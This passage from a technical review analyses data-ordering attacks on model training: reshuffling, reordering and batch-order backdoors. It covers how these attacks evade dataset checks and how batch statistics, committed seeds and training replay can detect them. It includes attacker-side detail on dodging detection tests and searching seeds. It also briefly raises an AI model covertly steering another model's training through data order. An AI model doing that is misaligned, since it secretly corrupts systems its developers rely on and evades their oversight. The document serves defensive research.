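This reply is convincing only for some positions. Loading code with read-only access can't change the stored images, but it can add a trigger to a copy in memory, just as ordinary augmentation crops a copy. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that augmentation's changes are temporary and never reach the stored dataset. An attacker in the loading code would therefore usually do better to edit the examples in memory, which is more effective than reordering them and still leaves the stored files intact. Attackers in the storage system also gain little from leaving the content alone if the training program checks each file against its own hash, because image 40 served in place of image 812 would fail the check just as an edited image would.

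An order-only attack makes the most sense for someone who can change the seed, the shuffle setting or the order list, but not the data or the loading code. At ByteDance, that could be someone with permission to write the order lists but not the data files. It also makes sense for a company that wants to deceive an auditor. The company in the credit-scoring example could edit its data freely, but it wants to show that the data represent the whole population.

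The same reader described a pull request, a proposed change to shared code, that claims to make training more reproducible and adds one line fixing the random seed. The reader suggested that this line could ruin training or plant a backdoor. It would look harmless to a reviewer because fixing the seed is normal practice, and the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, explains how to do it. But a seed only selects one of the orders that the shuffling code can already produce, which gives an attacker far less control than choosing every batch. To find a harmful seed, the attacker would also need to rehearse the training with the same data and code, and a later change to either could stop the seed from working.

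LeDoux raises the possibility that an AI model that helps train another could covertly influence it through data order. A model that writes training code would presumably have the same opportunities to do this as a person who writes such code.

Another reader of the blog post suggested changing the order in which a program crawls Wikipedia, since someone checking the result would find every page present and nothing added. That would only work if the developer trained on the pages in the order they arrived, because shuffling them would erase the attacker's order.

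### How developers miss faulty randomness

Shumailov and colleagues claim that developers rarely test or enforce random sampling, but they offer no survey to support this. A bug that programmers pointed out in 2021 provides some indirect evidence. It was common in projects that used PyTorch with NumPy, a library for numerical work. PyTorch can split data loading between several worker processes. According to PyCoder's Weekly, each worker began as a copy of the main process, including the state of NumPy's random number generator. All the workers then produced the same "random" numbers, so they could crop or rotate different images in identical ways. Giving each worker a different seed when it started fixed the problem.

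In the PyTorch forum thread *Does __getitem__ of dataloader reset random seed?*, a user with only one worker reported a related problem, getting the same NumPy values at the same point in every epoch. Python's own random number generator didn't cause the problem.

These faults typically affected augmentation but not the order of the data, because PyTorch's standard sampler draws the indices in the main process without using NumPy. They show that developers can overlook faulty randomness in a data loader, but not that developers would overlook a faulty order.

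*Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports a mistake in how its training data was ordered. The researchers trained models that handle both images and text, using three seeds for each configuration to measure the variation between runs. The seed controlled the initial parameters but not the data shuffling, so all three runs used the same batches in the same order. The reported variation between runs therefore left out the effect of data order. The shared order was presumably a normal shuffle, so it probably didn't harm the models. The researchers gave a one-line fix but left the full correction for a later version of the paper.

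Records of the order can also be incomplete. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) analysed PolyPythia, a public collection of language models trained with different seeds, but had to leave out one seed because the release lacked the indices showing which data that run had used. None of these cases involved an attacker, and they don't show how many developers check their sampling.

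### No known attack outside research

No confirmed data-ordering attack on a real training system appears to be public. The nearest known case is sabotage at ByteDance in 2024. The company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with model training (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, Fortune).

The headline of that article put the damage at $10 million. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance said that online claims of millions of dollars in losses and more than 8,000 affected accelerators were exaggerated, and that the interference hadn't affected its online operations or other commercial projects. Yicai Global's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* blamed weak security, including a failure to restrict each person's access to certain parts of the system.

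Unverified posts online alleged that the intern had altered random seeds and data loaders, among other things. Even if the posts are true, they don't show that the intern chose an order to produce a particular result. But the case shows that an insider at a large AI company could disrupt training. No ordering attacks are known, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened, because an attack that leaves the dataset intact would be easy to mistake for a training run that went badly.

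### Would the attacks work on large language models?

Shumailov and colleagues tested their attacks only on small image and text classifiers, so the attacks' relevance to large language models is mostly inferred. Several features of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a language model, would make the attacks harder.

The attacker in the 2021 paper records the data during the first epoch and reorders them in later ones, but pre-training may last only one epoch or a few. Chen and colleagues report that in large-scale pre-training, samples are rarely reused soon enough to be worth caching. An attacker who intercepts data on the way to a single-epoch run could hold some of them in a buffer and sort those, but couldn't rank the whole dataset.

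If the training order is written to a list in advance, an attacker who can read the data and edit the list would not face this obstacle. The attacker could score every sample with a small public model before training starts, then write a harmful order for the entire run. Scoring with a model 1% of the victim's size would take about 0.3% of the computation needed to train the victim on the same data. The 2021 attacker ranked the data again every epoch, but these scores would go out of date as the victim learned. An attacker who could also read the checkpoints and rewrite the list for later steps could correct for this during the run.

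Batch size also affects how well these attacks work. A language model might train on batches of 1,024 sequences, while the 2021 experiments used batches of 32 to 128 examples. For the reasons given earlier, the larger batches should hinder reordering and gradient matching but give little protection against reshuffling.

Language models also generally use layer normalisation or a close relative instead of batch normalisation. These methods normalise each token (a word or part of a word) using only its own features, so normalisation doesn't make an example's gradient depend on the rest of the batch. That removes one likely cause of the severe damage to the ResNets. But grouping may still matter because of sequence packing, in which the data loader joins several short documents into one training sequence. Unless the model blocks attention between documents, its predictions for one document can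 depend on the documents packed before it. An attacker who chose the order before packing could then change the gradients directly, although nobody appears to have tested this as an attack.

Experiments suggest that the choice of random order usually makes only a small difference in pre-training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a model of 300 million parameters five times with the same initial parameters but different data orders. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0072, compared with 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied and 0.0082 when both varied, though five runs are too few to show whether these figures really differ. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a baseline model of 3 billion parameters with three seeds, which changed both the initial parameters and the data order. The model's average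 score on a set of benchmarks was between 54.0 and 54.5 for all three seeds.

Individual benchmarks can be less stable. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in accuracy between runs of models with 1.3 billion parameters. Substantial variation remained when every run used the same data order, so order can't be the whole cause. In the PolyPythia analysis, the kinds of text that contributed most to learning at each stage were broadly the same under different orders.

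All of these orders were random, so they can't show what the worst order would do. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to testing deliberate ordering. It trained Pythia models, a family of public language models, on the same text in random order and in three orders based on measures of linguistic difficulty. The models went through the same sequence of learning phases whatever the order. For the smaller models, the sorted orders gave less noisy gradients and fewer signs of instability late in training than random order, and the differences narrowed in larger models. Sorting a text collection therefore doesn't necessarily disrupt training. But the sorted orders were meant to help the models, and they were based on linguistic features instead of loss. Sorting also changed which sources the text came from at different stages, so the study can't isolate the effect of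 difficulty.

Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, resembles the 2021 experiments more closely because the batches are usually smaller and the model often sees each example several times. *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026) fine-tuned translation models on ten different selections of examples, with ten shuffles of each. It attributed a large share of the variation in translation quality to the shuffling when there were 100 or 500 examples. The true share may be lower if the random seeds used for shuffling also changed other random parts of training.

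Fine-tuning is therefore probably more exposed to data-ordering attacks than pre-training, especially when a customer sends the data to an outside service. The service would have the examples and the model, and would control the sampler. It could also alter the model's parameters directly, so it would have little reason to attack by reordering the data unless it expected the customer to check the rest of its work.

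## Why dataset checks miss these attacks, and which checks see them

Most defences against poisoned training look for evidence in the dataset, such as a changed file, a wrong label or a cluster of odd examples. A data-ordering attack leaves no such evidence, because every example and label is genuine. Any evidence of the attack would be in the batches that reached the model.

### Hashes, signatures and wrong labels

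A hash of the dataset can't reveal a change in order. Signed software offers a little more protection. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) discusses two systems, in-toto and Sigstore, that protect machine-learning libraries from malicious modification. These could expose a malicious sampler swapped in on the victim's machine, but not one that was already faulty or malicious when its publisher signed it.

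An attack that doesn't alter the images can still leave evidence in the dataset. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) describes FLIP, an attack that changes only labels. The attacker trains a model on a backdoored copy of the dataset and records how its parameters change. The attacker then searches for labels that would make the parameters of a model trained on the clean images change in the same way. This resembles the gradient matching in batch-order backdooring (BOB), except that the attacker chooses wrong labels instead of selecting batches. Each flipped label contradicts its image, and an auditor could find that mismatch in the dataset.

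### Outlier filters

Outlier filters delete examples that look unusual for their class. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) describes a "sphere" filter, which removes points too far from the centre of their class, and a "slab" filter, which measures distance only along the line between two class centres. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) tests several others, including one that removes points far from their nearest neighbours. In its experiments, each filter removed 5% of every class.

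A filter that removes 5% of CIFAR-10's training images would delete 2,500 of them, and after an ordering attack all of those would be genuine. The filter might weaken the attack slightly because it could remove examples with extreme gradients, which are the most useful to an attacker, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for outliers inside the trained network instead of in the raw images. They train a network on the suspect data, then, for each class,

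1. record the numbers that a late layer produces for each image (its representation);
2. subtract the class average from each representation;
3. find the direction in which the results vary most;
4. score each image by its squared distance along that direction and delete the highest scorers.

Finally, they retrain the network on what is left. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the method often removed all the poisoned images.

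The supporting theorem assumes that a poisoned class contains a clean population and a corrupted one, with the corrupted one making up a share ε of the class. If neither population has a standard deviation above σ in any direction, the method can separate them when their means are at least √(6/ε)·σ apart, which is about 11σ when 5% of the class is corrupted.

An unmodified class has no corrupted population. A network backdoored through data ordering might have learned to respond strongly to the trigger, but no training image contains the trigger, so none would stand out. The method deletes images anyway, so a defender who allowed for 250 poisoned images per class would remove 375 from each, or 3,750 genuine images across CIFAR-10.

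The method can fail even when the dataset does contain poison. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on poisoned images whose representations closely resembled those of clean ones. Although the poisoned class was known and the method could flag 135 of the 800 images, it found none of the 100 poisoned ones for most pairs of classes. Researchers still use and tune the method. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) does so for models of program code.

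### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, take the outputs of a network's last hidden layer, compress them and split each class into two clusters. The clustering method, k-means, produces two clusters whether or not anyone has poisoned the data, so they propose three ways to judge the split:

- **Size.** In their experiments, over 99% of the poisoned examples fell into a separate cluster from the legitimate ones, while a clean class split into roughly equal halves.
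- **Separation.** A standard measure called the silhouette score is high when two clusters fit the data well, which suggests poison.
- **Reclassification.** The defender retrains the network without one cluster, then checks whether the new network gives the removed images their original label.

An unmodified dataset should normally pass all three. If the defender removes a cluster of genuine cat images, the retrained network should still recognise most of them as cats. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker can't manipulate the training process, so their method wasn't meant to catch an ordering attack.

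*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) comes close to testing the method on such an attack, because it studies backdoors in models nobody attacked. Sets of images that included triggered ones had silhouette scores similar to clean sets, and many clean sets scored near the top. The defender in this test had triggered images to examine, which the victim of an ordering attack wouldn't have.

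### What the accuracy curve shows

Shumailov and colleagues call their attack "very stealthy" because all the data are genuine and some variants don't repeat any examples. That description is fair if a developer only inspects the dataset, but some of what the developer can see during training can reveal the attack.

Reshuffling reduced the image classifiers to near-random guessing, which would be obvious on any accuracy curve. The developer might still blame the learning rate or a bug, especially on a new dataset where nobody knows what accuracy to expect. Sorting from low to high loss should also make the loss visibly climb from batch to batch within each epoch, then drop when the next epoch begins.

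Reordering with frozen batches looks more like a common training problem. The CIFAR-10 models memorised their training images, which most developers would call overfitting. The single-epoch attack caused a sudden fall in accuracy at epoch 10, but the 3-point deficit left at epoch 100 would be hard to notice without an unattacked run for comparison.

Measuring accuracy is almost no help in detecting a backdoor. BOB barely changed the image classifier's ordinary accuracy, and the attack by Li and colleagues lowered accuracy by less than one point.

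### Counting how often each example appears

If a program uses every example once per epoch, each example should have been used exactly ten times after ten epochs. Replacement changes these counts. According to the main text of the 2021 paper, BOB served up to 280 matched batches of 32 images each, or 8,960 uses, most of which would show up as extra or missing appearances. Reordering and reshuffling keep every count correct, so counting can't detect them.

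Keeping the counts takes little storage, since a list of CIFAR-10's index numbers takes about 200 kilobytes per epoch, compared with about 150 megabytes for the images. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that saving augmented data would mean storing a new copy of the dataset every epoch, and that developers typically don't collect or review augmented data.

A log of index numbers records only what the sampler requested. If the storage system returns image 40 in place of image 812, the log will look normal. The defender could fingerprint the images instead, but must do so after the last point the attacker controls and before augmentation changes the pixels. This is impossible if the attacker controls the augmentation code.

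Counting how often each image is used is also less informative when the program draws examples with replacement. An image would then appear ten times on average in ten epochs, with a standard deviation of about three, so one or two extra uses wouldn't be evidence of an attack. Even where counts must be exact, an attacker could hold back selected images until the end of the last epoch and build the matched batches from those, and every image would still appear once in that epoch. The 2021 experiments didn't include this kind of attack, which would implant a backdoor by reshuffling alone.

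### Testing whether the batches look random

The contents and sequence of the batches offer more evidence than the counts. The simplest test is to count the classes in each batch. In a random batch of 32 images from ten balanced classes, each image after the first has a one-in-ten chance of matching the first image's class, so the probability of a single-class batch is about 10⁻³¹. Even one such batch is proof of a faulty or malicious sampler, unless the developer asked for it. A rule that flagged any batch with 15 or more images from one class would raise a false alarm in only about one in seven 100-epoch runs on CIFAR-10.

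Sorting by loss calls for a different test, which measures the variance of the average loss across batches. If the losses of individual examples have variance s², the average loss of a random batch of 32 has variance s²/32, because high and low losses mostly cancel. Sorting puts similar losses together so they no longer cancel, and the variance of the batch averages can rise almost to s², which is 32 times its normal value. The test applies to all four of the 2021 sorting policies because they produce the same batches.

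The increase will be smaller in practice, because a black-box attacker sorts by the surrogate's losses and the defender measures the victim's. If the two sets of losses are roughly linearly related with correlation r, the variance rises by a factor of about 1 + 31r². Even a correlation of 0.5 would raise it to nearly nine times its normal value. With 1,563 batches in an epoch, random sampling would typically move the measured variance by only about 4%, so the defender would almost certainly notice the increase.

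Reordering passes both tests because each batch keeps its original, random contents, but it changes the correlation between the average losses of successive batches. In random order, this correlation should be close to zero, give or take 0.025 over an epoch. Sorting the batches by loss, in either direction, pushes it towards 1. The oscillating policies alternate between high-loss and low-loss batches, which pushes it towards −1, so the defender has to look for deviations in both directions. The victim model's losses drift as it learns, so it would be better to score the batches with a saved copy that stays fixed during the epoch. That adds about a third to the training compute for each epoch tested.

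Frozen batches are easier still to detect. An epoch of CIFAR-10 in batches of 32 puts about 775,000 pairs of images together. After a fresh shuffle, only about 480 of those pairs should meet again in the next epoch, but if an attacker replays the batches, all of them will. (So will they in the programs, mentioned earlier, that shuffle only the order of fixed batches.)

The 2021 paper includes none of these tests, and nobody seems to have tried them on its attacks. Li and colleagues propose auditing the sample order and monitoring the network's activations, but don't evaluate either method.

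The nearest existing tool is RNGGuard, by Prabhu and colleagues. They found no machine-learning framework that runs its random number generators through a full set of statistical tests. RNGGuard intercepts PyTorch's random functions, including the one that shuffles index numbers, and can warn the user when the functions' output doesn't follow the expected distribution. The researchers cite data ordering as a threat but demonstrate the tool on an attack that tampers with a model's initial weights. Testing every random value raised the time for one training epoch from 15 seconds to 132.

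A test of distributions can't distinguish a shuffled list from a sorted one when applied to the whole list, because both contain the same index numbers. RNGGuard also can't detect changes that an attacker makes after the shuffling function has finished. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), which describes an attack through a random number generator, calls for official tests of the distributions that machine learning uses. For shuffling, those tests would also have to check order.

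### Why a few matched batches are hard to find

BOB needs only a handful of matched batches, while an epoch of CIFAR-10 has about 1,560. Each matched batch is the best of 300 random draws, so about five batches in an ordinary epoch would match the poisoned gradient equally well by chance. A defender who knew that gradient might notice ten extra matches, but the defender doesn't know it and has no obvious way to decide which of a network's millions of gradient directions to check.

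A defender might catch BOB by pooling class counts over several successive batches, even where a test of single batches would fail. As noted earlier, gradient matching may favour batches with about nine images from the target class instead of the usual three. One such batch would not reveal an attack, since about 50 batches in a normal epoch contain nine or more images from some class. But five in a row would contain about 45 images from the target class instead of about 16, which should happen by chance less than once in a billion times. Pooling would help only if the matched batches do have this skew.

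An attacker who knows about these tests can try to pass them, but doing so restricts the attack. If the defender raises an alarm when the variance of batch losses is 20% above normal, a reshuffling attacker has to keep the standard deviation no more than about 10% above normal, whereas a full sort would raise it 5.7 times. Since reshuffling seems to work by making batches unrepresentative, this limit would probably remove most of its effect. A reordering attacker who must avoid correlated losses can't sort by loss at all, though sorting had no clear effect with fresh data.

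A BOB attacker could spread out the matched batches or fill more of each one with ordinary examples. Spreading them out gives the normal training in between a chance to undo their effect, and adding ordinary examples makes the match worse. The experiments don't show how much of the backdoor would remain.

The attacker could also skew a property that the defender doesn't test. For example, a batch of unusually bright photographs can have an ordinary mix of classes and an ordinary average loss. Adding tests narrows the attacker's choices but can't rule out an attack. The defender could instead check the order itself by replaying the shuffle from a committed seed.

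### Inspecting the finished model

A customer who receives only the trained model can still look for a backdoor in it. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods, of which Neural Cleanse is the most commonly studied. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the model predict that class. A class that needs an unusually small change is probably the target of a backdoor.

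"Unusually small" means more than two median absolute deviations below the median. Suppose nine classes need changes of size 46, 47 and so on up to 54, and the tenth needs a change of 12. The median is 49.5 and the median distance from it is 2.5, so the tenth class is 15 deviations below the median and is flagged. If its trigger needed a change of 45, it would be only 1.8 deviations below and would pass.

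BOB's most successful trigger, a flag pattern that spans the whole image, is a poor fit for Neural Cleanse, which assumes a small trigger. TABOR, a related method, assumes a geometric shape or a symbol in a corner. But if BOB mainly raises the target class's score on every image, a small, different change might be enough to make the model predict that class. Neural Cleanse could then identify the target class but reconstruct a pattern that looks nothing like the flag.

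Nobody appears to have published a test of trigger reconstruction on a backdoor implanted through data ordering. Jia and colleagues mention in a footnote that reordering alone could implant a backdoor, but they don't list such an attack among those they tested. They found that an attacker who controls training can evade Neural Cleanse by lowering the learning rate on backdoored data. A malicious training service could do this, but a data-ordering attacker can't.

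Reconstructing a trigger wouldn't prove that an attack took place, because normally trained models can have backdoors too. If the attacker only wanted to degrade or slow training, there is no trigger to reconstruct.

In the table below, only the accuracy column reports measurements. The other columns come from reasoning that assumes the program draws examples without replacement and the defender can see the batches the model actually received. The table omits dataset inspection because inspection can't detect any of these attacks.

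| Attack | Measured effect on accuracy | Example counts | Contents of each batch | Sequence of batches | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-class batches for one epoch | Training progress reset | Miss it | Reveal it | Reveals it if classes run in blocks | No trigger |
| Reshuffling by loss | Usually a large fall, up to 80 points | Miss it | Reveal it through the spread of losses | Reveals it | No trigger |
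| Reordering, frozen batches | Falls 10 to 25 points on images; no clear effect on news | Miss it | Miss it | Reveals it, as do repeated pairs | No trigger |
| Reordering, fresh batches | No clear effect | Miss it | Miss it | Reveals it | No trigger |
| Batch-order poisoning of one image | Falls by up to 10 points | Reveal it unless the attacker balances them | Probably miss it | Might reveal a run of matched batches | No general trigger |
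| BOB | Little or no fall on images; about 5 points on news with batches of 32 | Reveal it unless the attacker balances them | Probably miss it | Might reveal a run of matched batches | Untested; the flag is probably too large |
| 100 chosen images placed first | Falls 0.9 points | Miss it | Unclear | Unclear | No trigger |

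## Verifying randomness and training runs as countermeasures

In the conclusion of *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov and colleagues write that developers should be able to "show the provenance of randomness used to select batches and datapoints". They compare SGD to cryptography, which also fails when someone tampers with the random numbers. They don't explain how to show this provenance, but standard cryptographic tools offer one way.

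### A protocol for a provably random order

Suppose a developer wants to convince an outside auditor that nobody chose the order of the training data. They could proceed as follows:

1. **Commit to the data.** The developer hashes each example together with its label and index number, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash remains. The developer publishes this final hash, the shuffling code, the batch size and the number of epochs.
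2. **Draw the seed jointly.** The developer and the auditor each pick a random 256-bit number and publish its hash. Once both hashes are public, they reveal the numbers. The seed is a hash of the two numbers combined with the final hash from step 1.
3. **Derive the order.** For each epoch, a cryptographic random number generator takes the seed and the epoch number as its starting point and shuffles the index numbers.
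4. **Check every delivery.** The training program hashes each example it receives and compares the result with the committed hash for the index that should come next.

The structure in step 1 is a hash tree, or Merkle tree. Changing a single pixel changes the final hash, so the developer can't adjust the data after seeing the seed. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, the tree has 16 levels, and an auditor can check one image against the published hash using 16 other hashes, which total about 500 bytes.

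In step 2, neither side can steer the seed, because each commits to a number before seeing the other's. The seed is random as long as one of the two numbers is. But whoever reveals second can work out the seed before revealing their number, and may refuse to continue if they dislike it. The auditor should therefore count a refusal as a failed audit instead of starting again with new numbers.

The same seed should also determine the random crops and rotations used in data augmentation. According to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, an earlier attack used the randomness of augmentation to plant backdoors.

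The protocol would take little computation on a dataset of this size. An ordinary processor can hash all of CIFAR-10 in about a second, and shuffling takes roughly one random number per example.

### Which attackers the protocol stops

The protocol allows only one sequence of examples, so it rules out reordering, reshuffling and replacement. A disk or storage manager that returns image 40 instead of image 812 fails the check in step 4. A sampler that requests the wrong image also fails, because the training program derives the order itself. Editing the seed or the shuffle setting in shared code doesn't help an attacker, because the seed comes from the joint draw and the auditor has a copy of the shuffling code.

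Loading code is harder to monitor. The program must check each image after the loading code has finished with it but before augmentation changes the pixels. An attacker with full control of the operating system could also wait until an image passes the check and then swap it in memory.

The protocol cannot detect a compromised trainer. The program that checks the images also trains the model, so whoever controls it can derive the correct order, write it in the log and train on different batches. The company in the credit-scoring example could do this, as could an outsourced training service. The protocol shows which order they should have used, but an auditor needs other evidence that they used it.

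The trainer could supply that evidence by running the training inside a secure enclave (a protected part of a processor) or by producing a cryptographic proof of the computation. Jia and colleagues judged such techniques too resource-intensive to be practical in 2025. The main alternative is for someone else to repeat some of the training.

### How much harm a chosen seed can do

Someone who picks the seed alone can generate many orders and keep the most harmful one. If some property of the order follows a bell curve, the most extreme of a thousand random orders lies, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations from the mean. The figure is about 4.9 for a million orders and about 6.3 for 4.3 billion, the number of possible 32-bit seeds.

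An attacker who can choose any order is far more powerful than one limited to a search of this kind. CIFAR-10's images have about 10^213,000 possible orders, and nearly all the orders useful to an attacker are too rare for such a search to find. The table shows how large a share of the final images, in batches of 32, an attacker could draw from one chosen class.

| Final stretch of training | Typical random order | Best of a million seeds | Free choice of order |
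|---|---|---|---|
| 1 batch | 10% | about 42% | 100% |
| 10 batches | 10% | about 19% | 100% |
| 100 batches | 10% | about 13% | 100% |

An attacker can search for a random seed that noticeably skews the mix of classes in one batch, but the skew shrinks over a longer series of batches. The attacker needs only the labels to calculate each class's share, so one computer could search a million seeds within a day.

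Searching for an order that directly harms the finished model takes much more compute, because the attacker has to train a model for every seed. In the pre-training experiment described earlier, the final loss varied across data orders with a standard deviation of 0.0072. If the losses follow a normal distribution that far into the tail, the worst of a million orders would raise the loss by only about 0.035, and finding it would take a million training runs.

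Backdoors are a greater worry. BOB picks the best of 300 random batches each time, whereas an attacker choosing a seed must find one that happens to put several good matches at the end of training. Each additional matched batch multiplies the number of seeds to try by 300. Matching ten batches would take about 6 × 10²⁴ seeds, but matching three would take only about 27 million, and Shumailov and colleagues report that most of their models needed three to five.

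The attacker would still have to predict the model's parameters near the end of training, which depend on the seed. That might be feasible in fine-tuning, where the parameters move less. The 2021 experiments didn't test an attack through the seed. But this calculation is a good reason to draw the seed jointly, even though a person choosing it alone would have little control over most properties of the order.

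### Attacks on the random number generator

An honestly chosen seed doesn't help if the generator that expands it is compromised. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson showed how much a small change to a generator can damage randomised smoothing, a way of measuring how stable a classifier's answer is. They didn't attack data order.

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input thousands of times and counts how often the classifier gives each answer. It uses these counts to calculate a certified radius, the distance within which changes to the input should not alter the answer. The calculation assumes the noise follows a bell curve.

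The researchers edited NumPy's random number generator to alter the noise. In one version, the generator turned some negative noise values positive. On a sample of 500 CIFAR-10 images, the strongest setting inflated the certified radius by up to 81 times. The subtlest setting inflated it by up to 18 times, but only about 9% of the images they compared had a radius at least 1.5 times too large.

NIST publishes a suite of 15 statistical tests for cryptographic generators. Even the three most sensitive tests needed samples of more than 100,000 bits to be effective against the subtlest attack settings, although NIST's recommended minimum for those tests is 100 bits. The full suite takes hours to run, so developers can't use it to monitor training continuously.

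An attacker who controls the random number generator could probably manipulate a shuffle more than noise. If the attacker knows how the shuffling code uses random numbers, they can make the generator output numbers that produce the desired order. They could do this for a single epoch and let the generator run normally the rest of the time.

A generator that passes every test may still be predictable to its designer. Dahiya and the other researchers cite Dual EC DRBG, a generator backdoored by the US National Security Agency (NSA), which pushed NIST to include it in a standard. Predicting the data order would help an attacker who can also poison the data, by revealing when each poisoned example will reach the model, but it wouldn't let the attacker control the order.

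The protocol above does not need statistical tests, because the auditor runs the published algorithm on a separate machine with a separate copy of the generator, and any difference between the two orders reveals a fault. Many machine-learning programs use fast generators instead of secure ones because they draw so many random values, but shuffling draws so few that a slower, cryptographic generator would barely lengthen training.

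### Replaying steps from a training log

To catch a dishonest trainer, a verifier can repeat part of the training and check that it leads to the same parameters. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposes a log for this purpose. The trainer saves the model's state at intervals and records which examples produced each saved state, together with signatures of those examples, the learning settings and other details needed to repeat the training.

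The verifier loads one saved state, θᵢ, trains on the recorded examples xᵢ and compares the result with the next saved state. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) writes the condition as

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

where g is the training rule, d measures the distance between two sets of parameters and ε is a tolerance. The verifier needs this tolerance because the same training steps rarely give exactly the same result on different hardware.

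This log was meant to help a developer prove ownership of a model or check outsourced training. It records the data order but doesn't require the order to be random, so a trainer who sorts the examples by loss and accurately logs the sorted batches will pass the check. Proving that nobody chose the order requires a committed seed, because replaying the run can only show that the trainer followed the logged order.

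The seed also makes it harder to forge the log by substituting batches that give nearly the same update, as described earlier. If the seed has already determined which examples belong in each batch, the forger cannot swap in others.

*Proof-of-Learning* appeared in March 2021, shortly before the paper on data-ordering attacks. Researchers soon found weaknesses in the original scheme, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes some of them.

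### Combining a committed order with replay

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) combines a committed data order with replay. The trainer hashes every example, joins the hashes to a 32-bit number it chooses, and hashes the result to get the seed. The seed determines both the initial parameters and the data order. The trainer later gives the verifier the data, the code and the saved checkpoints.

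Choi and colleagues wanted to stop a trainer from lying about which data produced a model. In their scheme, the dataset determines the training order, and changing one bit of the dataset produces a completely different order. A trainer who later swaps in a false dataset therefore can't make it fit the old checkpoints. They also designed the fixed order to prevent the data-ordering attack, which they cite as one way for a trainer to steer a model towards chosen parameters.

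But their scheme leaves the trainer more freedom than a joint draw would. The 32-bit number alone allows 4.3 billion orders. Before committing, the trainer can also add an unimportant example or list the data in a different sequence, and each change provides another 4.3 billion. This freedom matters little for their purpose, but it would help a trainer search for a harmful order.

A verifier can check the order without repeating all the training because language models temporarily memorise the data they have just trained on. For each example, the verifier calculates how much the model's loss on it fell between two checkpoints, relative to the change on data the model never trained on. Examples from the most recent stretch of training tend to show the largest falls. The verifier then takes examples that the trainer claims came from that stretch and counts how many show a fall larger than the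 median for the whole training set. If the trainer used some other order, about half should exceed the median. With 100 sampled examples, a count of 65 or more would happen by chance less than 0.2% of the time.

This test and the other lightweight checks add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training if the verifier samples 1% of the examples. For each sampled position, the verifier computes four losses, and each takes about a third as much work as a training step, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3.

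The order test cannot rule out an ordering attack, because it detects only whether an example was used between two given checkpoints. In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. An attacker could sort the examples by loss within each 1,000-step stretch and still pass the test. The test is also weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low and memorisation is weaker, and this is when BOB supplies its matched batches.

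Repeating a stretch of training gives much stronger evidence. Repeating one of the 18 stretches takes about 5.6% as much computation as the original run. A verifier who repeats three at random has a one-in-six chance of catching an attack that affects only one stretch. A verifier worried about BOB should always include the last stretch.

Even then, the tolerance could hide a change of order. Choi and colleagues showed that repeating a stretch of training reveals undisclosed data, whether the trainer added 5% from a different source or 50% from the same source. Under plain SGD, reordering the declared data leaves the main part of the update unchanged, so it may move the parameters less than adding data does. The attacks that Choi and colleagues simulated added data, omitted data, joined two training runs or invented checkpoints. None changed only the order, so the experiments don't show how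 large a deviation reordering alone would cause.

The scheme has other limits. The verifier needs access to confidential data and parameters, and hardware that can repeat the training steps. The trainer has to know the dataset in advance, which rules out reinforcement learning, where a model generates its training data as it learns. If the data arrives in instalments, the trainer can derive a new seed for each one, as long as each instalment is large enough to make its order hard to guess.

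### Replaying training exactly

An exact replay would remove the tolerance. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) developed a method in which an auditor repeats the training and can contest the result. The method is "optimistic" because it relies on the auditor to expose a false step instead of requiring the trainer to prove that each step is correct.

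Different types of GPU round long calculations differently, and these small differences grow over thousands of updates. In Srivastava and colleagues' method, the trainer calculates with more precision than the final numbers need, rounds the intermediate results and tells the auditor which way it rounded borderline cases. They reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia GPU, for ResNet-50 and for a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters.

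When a replay of the training run must match exactly, the verifier no longer has to decide how much deviation is suspicious. Swapping two batches would almost always change some of the final parameters. But a verifier who replays a sorted list of batches will reproduce the attacked model, so the order must come from a committed seed here too.

Srivastava and colleagues report that their method takes much less time and storage than systems that produce cryptographic proofs. But an auditor who repeats the whole run still needs about as much computation as the trainer, plus the computation added by the extra precision.

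### Comparing several training services

A customer with little computing power can instead pay several cloud providers and compare their results. Jia and colleagues split the training into short sub-runs. One provider does all of them, and the customer has other providers repeat a random selection from the same starting parameters. Honest providers should return similar models, so a model that differs unusually from the others suggests that its provider has interfered.

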